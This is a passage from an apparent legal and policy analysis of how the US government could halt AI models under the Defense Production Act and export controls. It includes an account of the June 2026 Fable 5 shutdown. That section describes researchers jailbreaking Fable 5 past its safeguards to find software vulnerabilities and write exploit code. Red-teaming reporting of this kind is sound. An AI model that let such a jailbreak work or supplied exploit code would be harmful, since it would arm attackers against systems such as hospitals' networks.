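The company would also have a harder case to make in public. Amodei could say that refusing the Pentagon's terms protected soldiers and civilians from an unreliable technology. But if officials produced credible evidence that attackers were using a model against hospitals, an executive who kept it running would be accepting a risk to the public, which would be especially awkward for a company that presents itself as careful about safety.

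But a company has far more reason to fight a complete halt. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while withdrawing a leading commercial model could quickly cost a developer more than that. The Act is also a poor legal basis for a halt. Lawyers could plausibly defend the contractual demand in February under the Act's language about conditions, but a company told to stop supplying everyone would have better grounds to defy the government's threat.

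Another reason for a company to insist on a formal order is that section 707 of the Act protects people from liability for damages or penalties that result from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. Baker reads this as covering breach-of-contract claims but not torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. Suppose a developer has promised a hospital network a year of access to a model but ends it early, and the network sues. The developer can cite section 707 if it was complying with a formal order. If it acted after a phone call in which an official merely mentioned the Act, it may have no order to cite, and its protection would depend on the contract.

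OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's June shutdown suggest that companies will restrict models when the government presses them, but neither publicly involved the Act. Threatening to use the Act would probably help the government most when it requests a short delay or limited access, because a company might rather agree than risk a test case. The threat would be less persuasive if the Act were the only basis for demanding an indefinite halt.

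### Reactions to the ultimatum

Critics from several political camps objected to the February threat. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that Congress had not passed the Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that using the Act as a weapon would destroy bipartisan support for keeping it strong. Congress had to renew most of the Act by September 30, so alienating lawmakers could put the power behind the threat at risk.

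Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was trying to bully a leading American company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called the threat executive overreach. She worried that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do, and that foreign governments might make similar demands of American developers.

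Lee and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, think the threat was probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history, made by an administration that had promised to deregulate. If they mean its legal effect, that is an exaggeration, because the government issued no order under the Act. They also take the Pentagon's position seriously. Elected officials, Congress and the courts are accountable for how the military behaves, and a supplier's contract is an odd place to decide which lawful operations the military may conduct.

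Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the court had underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But he accepted that a company may "decline its business" with the government, which supports replacing Anthropic more than using the Act to keep it as a supplier.

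### No rule to follow and little to review

The broader objection to governing by threat is that companies can't tell in advance what the law requires. A company that received a formal allocation order could check it against Commerce's rules, and its competitors could see what the government considered unacceptable. Hegseth's warning set a deadline, but Anthropic could not be sure whether he would compel new contract terms or a new model.

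The same complaint came up later in the year about the government's wider AI policy. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for government access to new models, so it was unclear which models it covered.

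Officials can apply informal pressure within hours and drop it if new tests show a model is safer than they feared, and a company can suggest a narrower remedy than the one officials had in mind. Baker favors consultation for reasons like these. But he also wants the government to settle the limits of its powers before a crisis by asking the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for its view and Congress for clearer guidance on allocation.

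Courts can sometimes examine a threat. The California judge reviewed Hegseth's social media post because it had immediate consequences for Anthropic and its customers, and she used his earlier warning about the Act as evidence of motive. But she had no reason to decide whether the Act would have authorized what he threatened. A company that gives in has even less reason to seek a ruling, since a lawsuit could damage its relationship with the government and expose trade secrets. Baker notes that the Act has produced surprisingly little litigation outside disputes over foreign investment, and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

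## How courts would test a halt order

A company that wanted a court to rule on a halt order would probably obey it first and sue the same day. Willful disobedience is a crime under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, and few executives would risk up to a year in prison when they could challenge the order without breaking the law. A company that defied the order might argue that it hadn't acted willfully because it honestly thought the order was invalid, but that defense is uncertain, and the company could raise it only after prosecutors had brought charges.

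The government could also enforce the order without prosecuting anyone, because Section 706 of the Act lets the president ask a court to order compliance. Once he shows that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the court "shall" grant an injunction or similar order, according to the U.S. Code, and the government doesn't have to post a bond. The company could reply that the Act doesn't authorize the order, so ignoring it isn't a violation, but it would be arguing this after disobeying. If Congress let the Act lapse in the meantime, the government could still sue or prosecute over the earlier disobedience.

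### From the order to a first ruling

The company would first ask for a temporary restraining order, as Charlie Bullock expected of Anthropic in February. This short emergency ruling would suspend the halt until a judge could hear both sides properly.

The judge would consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it faces harm that money can't repair later, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. The company should have a strong case for irreparable harm. Lost revenue doesn't usually count because the winner of a lawsuit can recover it as damages, but the federal government is generally immune from damages for issuing an invalid order. Customers who switched to a rival might also never come back.

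The company would have more trouble with the balance of hardship and the public interest. Suppose officials give the judge sworn statements that attackers are using the model against hospitals. Even if she thinks the company will probably win on the law, she may not want to let the model back online before examining the evidence. She might restore access for verified business customers and leave the public service off. The model could therefore stay at least partly offline for several weeks even if the company has the better legal case.

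Past disputes over presidential economic orders have moved at very different speeds. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, a judge refused the next day to block the seizure temporarily. Another judge ruled for the owners three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court settled the case on the 55th day of the seizure. The emergency tariffs of 2025 lasted roughly a year, and the government collected more than $200 billion before the Supreme Court ruled against them. A Title I order to restart a California oil pipeline came in March 2026, and the main federal ruling in that dispute followed in August.

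A 30-day halt could end before any court reached a final decision. The government would then argue that nothing remained to decide. Courts make an exception when a dispute is likely to recur and would end too soon to be fully litigated. The company could rely on this exception if officials seemed ready to issue another order.

### What the tariff decision held

The company would mainly argue that the Act doesn't authorize a halt. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the best recent guide to how the justices might approach that question. Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. Six justices held that these words don't authorize tariffs, but not all for the same reasons.

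The reasoning that all six joined used ordinary methods of reading a statute. IEEPA's long list of things a president may do includes investigating, regulating and prohibiting, but it doesn't mention tariffs or duties. Tariffs are taxes, and the government couldn't identify any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it says so clearly and sets limits.

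Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires "clear congressional authorization" for a power this large. They cited the economic stakes and noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence. They compared the case with earlier ones in which the Court had refused to find authority to cancel $430 billion in student loans or impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. They also rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes.

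Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough without the doctrine. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs. The doctrine therefore had only three votes in this case, but it remains law under earlier decisions such as *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

The major questions doctrine may matter less in future. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin observes that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have ruled differently without it. Barrett now treats her version of the doctrine as an application of ordinary interpretation, so Levin thinks her support is "nominal at best". A company challenging a halt order should therefore begin with the ordinary meaning of "allocate", since it would have to find two more votes if it relied on the doctrine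 alone.

### What the decision means for a halt order

The company could use the tariff decision to compare the Defense Production Act with IEEPA. Congress let the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions in IEEPA, so it knew how to write a power to stop economic activity, but Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act has no such words. The company could add that in 76 years no president appears to have used the Act to ban a product because it was dangerous.

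The government would answer that the wartime suspension cases had settled the meaning of "allocate" before 1950. The Supreme Court rejected a similar historical argument for tariffs that traced a power from wartime decisions through several versions of an older statute. But the government's argument is stronger here, because the Supreme Court itself interpreted the same word in one of the suspension cases.

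The government can also argue that section 101(a) gives the president unusually wide discretion. The official summary of the tariff ruling contrasts IEEPA with section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, whose "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" had supported import license fees. The Defense Production Act's wording on manner, conditions and extent is at least as sweeping. The company would reply that section 232 expressly mentions duties, while Title I never mentions bans.

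A halt order also differs in that it isn't a tax. The three justices who used the major questions doctrine said it applied with particular force because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Title I is also openly a statute for directing the economy, so a court can't easily say that Congress never meant presidents to give companies orders. The court would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow halt orders.

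The government would probably argue that the order's economic effect is small. If a halt cost a company $10 million a day, a 30-day order would cost it $300 million, far below the sums in the major questions cases. But the justices in the tariff case also considered how much power the government was claiming. If "allocate" lets a president turn off one model because it is dangerous, he could presumably turn off every model, and perhaps take a car or a medicine off the market. That breadth is the company's best argument under the major questions doctrine. Even Mark and Scher (2025), whose paper *Governing AI R&D* is sympathetic to government approval of AI models, expect the doctrine to require new legislation for an approval system.

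The tariff decision strengthens the company's case against an order that simply removes a dangerous model, but it helps less against one that reserves the model for hospitals and banks.

### Whether the president could act without the Act

If the Act didn't authorize the order, the government might claim that the president's constitutional powers did. The main obstacle would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Act then still contained a requisition power, but Truman didn't use it, and the government told the Court that the Act's procedures were too cumbersome. Six justices held the seizure unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

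Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which describes three situations. A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power because he can use his own authority and everything Congress can delegate. If Congress has been silent, the result is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances. A president who acts against Congress's expressed or implied wishes has the least power because he can rely only on the powers the Constitution gives him alone.

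The company would say that a halt falls into the weakest category of presidential power, because Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, restricted control of the civilian market, and gave the president an express blocking power only for foreign takeovers. The government would say that Congress has never decided whether a president may halt an AI model, so the question remains open. Both positions are reasonable, but under either one the government would struggle to defend shutting down an American company's service to American customers. The president's own powers would count for more if the order covered only a model the military was operating.

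In the tariff case, Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A court that shared this worry would ask who decides when a model is dangerous enough to halt, and when the emergency ends.

### How far courts defer under Title I

Courts have usually given the government considerable freedom under Title I. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft maker for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. The maker blamed military work that the government had pressed it, often informally, to put first. The Fifth Circuit accepted that such requests could excuse the delays, writing that Congress had wanted to give the executive "great flexibility in molding its priorities policies". That passage is about which orders come first, so it doesn't settle whether the government may block an order altogether.

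The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a broader position in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (March 3, 2026). It advised the Energy Department that an order under the Act could make Sable Offshore, an oil company, restart a pipeline that California had kept closed. The office rejected the argument that "allocate" covers only the distribution of existing goods, because Congress had added services to what can be allocated, and services include efforts needed for production. It also cited the Commerce Department's rule that an order can make a person "refrain from taking certain actions".

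The opinion concluded that courts probably can't use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions, to review the government's finding of necessity. Section 101(a) depends on what the president "shall deem" necessary or appropriate. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that similar words about firing CIA employees gave judges no standard to apply.

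That argument would protect only part of a halt order. The Supreme Court still allowed the employee in *Webster* to pursue his constitutional claims, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that courts must find the best reading of a statute. A judge might therefore decline to review whether a model is dangerous but still decide for herself whether banning it counts as allocating it. The office's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and it doesn't discuss the major questions doctrine, although the tariff ruling had come out 11 days earlier.

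The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from sections 551 through 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contain the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on how agencies make decisions. The exemption doesn't prevent a lawsuit, because the sections on judicial review begin at 701.

The company could also argue that Commerce had broken its own allocation rules, since courts generally hold agencies to the rules they publish. If Commerce ordered a halt without identifying a supply problem or preparing the required plan, a judge could set the order aside without deciding what "allocate" means. This may be the company's easiest way to win, but the victory might not last, because Commerce could change its rules and issue a new order.

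In April, a California state judge held that the order in the pipeline dispute didn't override state rules, the Miami Herald reported. But on August 19, federal judge Stephen Wilson held that the order displaced any state law that conflicted with Sable's ability to operate the onshore pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He wrote that the Act gives the president "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry", as quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog.

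In July another federal judge, Dolly Gee, had read the Act more narrowly in a related case. She dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County because the company hadn't shown that contracts given priority under the order would displace any existing ones. She didn't decide whether the Act overrides state law. Goldberg (2026) reported in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* that California had appealed Wilson's ruling and that legal experts could recall no federal appeals court deciding the question. One of them, the former Justice Department lawyer Patrick Jacobi, argued that the government's new interpretation deserves no deference after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

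Wilson's ruling would help the government show that Title I orders can go beyond ordinary contracts. But the order before him required a company to produce something. The Justice Department had defended that kind of order by citing Congress's concern for domestic productive capacity, and a halt would take capacity out of use. If appeals courts preferred Gee's focus on contracts, the government would have even more trouble defending a halt, because there would be no competing contract to prioritize.

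### Whether a halt restrains speech

The company could argue that withdrawing a model violates the First Amendment, because people write with the model and read and publish the text it produces. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove or arrange posts. The Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech can itself be expression. Rozenshtein notes that several justices questioned how far this principle extends to algorithms. Justice Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a platform left such choices to an AI tool.

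A developer would argue that training a model to answer in certain ways is also an editorial choice, but nobody at the company chooses or even sees most of the answers.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit did not extend protection to object code in a 1999 encryption case. Mark and Scher also think the amendment probably protects what people write with a model, but not the model as a speaker with its own rights.

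Other scholars disagree about whether a model's outputs are protected speech. Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists because Americans have a right to receive it, so listeners' rights may not depend on who or what is speaking. Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. The company would probably have a stronger case arguing from its users' rights than from its own, because a halt would stop millions of people from using a tool they write with.

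The government would answer that it wants to stop what the model does, not what anyone says with it. A working program for breaking into a hospital network is more a tool than an expression of ideas. Courts often uphold rules that burden speech only incidentally if they serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. The government could add that users can still express the same ideas with other models.

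A court could find that a complete halt restricts too much. If the company could block hacking requests and leave everything else running, the government would have to explain why that wasn't enough. It might have a good answer if attackers kept getting around the block. Otherwise, a court might require a narrower order.

The government would face a much stricter test if the court called the order a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher explain that the government must then show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Proof of continuing attacks on hospitals might satisfy this test, but a general fear of misuse wouldn't. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient toward a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards. An emergency letter telling a company to shut down within 24 hours would have few or none of those safeguards.

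The officials' motive could change the result. If emails showed that they issued the order to punish the company for criticizing the president, or because they disliked the model's political answers, the speech objection could become the company's strongest argument.

### Compensation and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer could argue that a halt order takes a model's entire commercial value while the order is in force. It might cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that raisin growers were entitled to payment when the government required them to hand over part of their crop.

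The government would answer that it hasn't taken the model, because the company still has the weights and can use them when the order ends. When the government restricts property without acquiring it, courts usually consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the restriction. The last factor favors the government when the restriction is a temporary safety measure, and the gold mine owners lost a similar claim in *Central Eureka*. The company's claim would be much stronger if officials used its reserved chips without paying or took a copy of the weights. Even if the company won, it would normally receive money, perhaps years later, and the halt would remain in place.

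The same amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. A company with a running service could ask to see the reasons and evidence for the order and to respond to them before a neutral official. Mark and Scher consider due process concerns about an approval system negligible, but they advise lawmakers to specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to proceed. A company already serving customers has a clearer interest to protect than one still waiting for permission.

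The government would answer that in an emergency it may act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize poultry without a prior hearing when they thought it was rotten, since the owner could sue afterward. Officials could argue that stopping a model that helps attackers is at least as urgent. That argument is convincing for the first few days but gets weaker each week, because the government could hold a hearing while the model is offline.

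### The objections in order of strength

The government's case is strongest if officials have honest and credible evidence that attackers are using a model against hospitals. On those facts, the objections probably rank as follows.

| Rank | Objection | What the company would win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Act lets the president allocate a service, not ban it | An end to the order, and probably to similar orders |
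| 2 | Commerce didn't follow its allocation rules | An end to this order, until Commerce corrects the mistake |
| 3 | Congress gave no clear authority for so large a power | The same result as the first objection, with less certain support among the justices |
| 4 | The order restricts too much speech | Probably a narrower order |
| 5 | The company had no fair hearing | A hearing, possibly with the model still offline |
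| 6 | The government must pay for the loss | Money |

The second objection would rank highest if Commerce had skipped its procedures entirely, because a judge could accept it quickly and avoid a major ruling on presidential power. The first objection would be weaker if the order kept the model available to defenders.

### Whether section 707 protects a company that cuts off its customers

A company that obeys a halt order will break promises to its customers. Section 707 protects it from liability for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance", even if a court later rules the order invalid. Complying and suing is therefore safer than defying the order.

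Suppose a bank paid $12 million for a year's access to a model and lost access after nine months because of a halt order. Section 707 should defeat a claim for the cost of finding a replacement. But it may not let the AI company keep the $3 million for the last three months, because the bank could argue that it wants a refund rather than damages.

The company could have more difficulty if it shut down more than the order required, as Anthropic did under export controls in June 2026. If an order under the Act likewise covered only foreign nationals, an American customer who lost access might argue that section 707 did not protect the company. Section 707 covers acts that result even "indirectly" from compliance, which would help the company, especially if it had no practical way to cut off only foreign nationals.

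Whether section 707 gives immunity from claims other than contract claims is disputed. Suppose a hospital loses a model that it uses to check prescriptions to a halt order, and a patient dies after an error the model would have caught. If Baker is right that the section doesn't cover torts, the company could face a negligence claim. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the section does cover them. Goldberg reported that Wilson, in the pipeline case, rejected any suggestion in *Hercules Inc. v. United States*, a 1994 appeals court decision, that the immunity never applies to torts. The section's wording supports Wilson because it refers to damages without limiting them to breach of contract.

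*Hercules* shows that immunity under section 707 doesn't entitle a company to repayment by the government. Manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, had settled claims by veterans and wanted the government to cover the cost. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996. If a halt order leaves an AI company with legal bills or lost revenue, section 707 doesn't require the government to cover those losses.

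In the Sable pipeline case, the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that section 707 would probably protect the company from penalties under an earlier court settlement if it was complying with an order. Judge Wilson upheld the order but still fined Sable for violating the settlement, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M* (2026). An AI company under a halt order should therefore keep careful records of what the order required and when the company acted.

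A company that acts without a written order may still have some protection. *Eastern Air Lines* suggests that a court may excuse a company for yielding to an official's request to put military work first. That reasoning is harder to extend to a request to stop serving everyone. Customers abroad could also sue in their own courts, which might not recognize an American immunity.

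## How export controls took two AI models off the market in June 2026

No court has ruled on a halt order under the Defense Production Act. In the only public case of the government forcing a frontier model off the market, it used export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. A shutdown followed, and the public didn't regain access to Fable 5 until July 1.

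### The voluntary framework of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 to give the government early access to powerful models. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers who chose to take part would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners", which would get the model early.

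In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, not before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

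Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed this the same day, but warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still turn a voluntary review into a gatekeeping system.

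### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo.

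David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

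The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Anthropic no such details. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, according to R Street, a free-market think tank.

Anthropic disagreed that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government has published nothing to contradict them. If the results are right, the shutdown did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi.

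### The terms of the return

Access returned in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to his letter. Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users, and he was satisfied with the safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He didn't explain what that involved.

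Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, while Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on expanding access to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The supposed weakness of the old safeguards had been the reason for the shutdown, but Anthropic said researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

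Anthropic also announced four commitments. It would give officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. No public document makes these commitments a legal condition of lifting the controls. But Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's cooperation on releases when he explained why he was relaxing the controls, so the company had good reason to think its commitments were connected to that decision.

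### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, but it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was doing it "at the request of the US government". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

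No one has produced a legal order requiring OpenAI to wait those 12 days. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor's two newest models taken off the market within hours, after the competitor reportedly refused a request to pause.

### How a letter can create a license requirement

Commerce's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" exports, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Under the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods.

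Commerce usually controls an item by adding it to a published list. A Biden-era rule had put model weights on the list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Without a listing, the department used a faster method, the "is informed" letter, in which it privately notifies one company that certain transactions now require a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, and Commerce doesn't have to ask for public comment first.

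Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called that breadth unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

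The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in Ohio, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, since the person could take the knowledge there. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa does.

Suppose an Ohio hospital uses Fable 5 in its records software, and two of its 400 employees are nurses on temporary visas. On Commerce's theory, Anthropic would need a license each time one of them used the software. But Anthropic sees only requests from the hospital's account and can't tell which employee made them. It would have to cut off the whole hospital or rely on the hospital to keep the two nurses out. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time even for people who used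 the model directly, so the only sure way to comply that evening was to shut off everyone.

The order therefore didn't legally require a global withdrawal. With enough time, Anthropic might have built a system to check nationality and restored access for Americans.

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking goods by serial number. That objection is fair for weights that anyone can download, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the servers that run it. Commerce could easily get the model switched off, though separating foreign users from American ones was much harder.

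### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers check the two provisions Commerce had cited. The fullest public analysis, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, finds problems with both.

The first provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military-intelligence activity by users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadian civilians, and Commerce didn't identify any military-intelligence use of the models. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model could plausibly qualify, but Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting it.

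Commerce's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with them probably receives controlled technology. But an order limited to the weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that such an order might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

A user receives only the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would cover instructions for a cyberattack, but not a recipe. The Harvard essay replies that Commerce imposed the license requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

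This leaves access itself, which the order mainly restricted. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access isn't a release. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access to controlled American technology under export controls. Many members evidently thought current law didn't cover such access, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

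Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay objects that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover machine-readable object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of reverse engineering should turn ordinary use of a model into an export.

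Anthropic might also have cited section 734.7, an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. That argument is weaker for a hosted model because it is hard to reconcile with the company's main point that users never receive the software.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter was public. Based on the published text, the framework seems less plausible when applied to ordinary users, but still plausible for staff who handle the weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise reported that Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model.

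### Why a court might never decide

A company has fewer legal options for challenging an export order than for challenging an order under the Defense Production Act. Unlike that act, the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts Commerce's functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review as well as its rules on agency procedure. A company could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, but courts usually accept the latter argument only when officials have clearly violated a limit set by Congress.

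On June 23 another company, Legion Legaltech, sued in federal court in Washington. It argued that using a hosted model isn't a release of technology, and that the models and their answers are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls seven days later, giving the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

In a June 18 letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked Commerce to identify every authority it had relied on and to say whether it had followed interagency procedures. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

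### A foreign-access rule with a domestic aim

Even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality perfectly, the rule would have been an imprecise safety measure. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, while a French engineer working on the model's safeguards would have lost access. The government could reasonably answer that its main worry was foreign intelligence services and criminal groups, and that a partial barrier was better than none.

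However, its other statements suggest that it wanted nobody to use the model. It had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and a withdrawal would have affected Americans as much as foreigners. The official who spoke to Axios also wanted the model locked down until the government's own systems were safer. Transformer concluded that officials had used export controls to block everyone, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by ending all access. That is probably right, though no published internal document proves it.

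Some people suspected that the export order was motivated by hostility toward Anthropic. The Pentagon was still fighting the company in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this theory, as Lee (2026) recognized in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Hostility could still explain why Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request, but if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had also received a request before the order.

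### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the framework together form a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Conner used the same description in Lawfare in October, so the two articles represent one person's view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the June 2 order a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and Transformer had already described the Anthropic order in similar terms.

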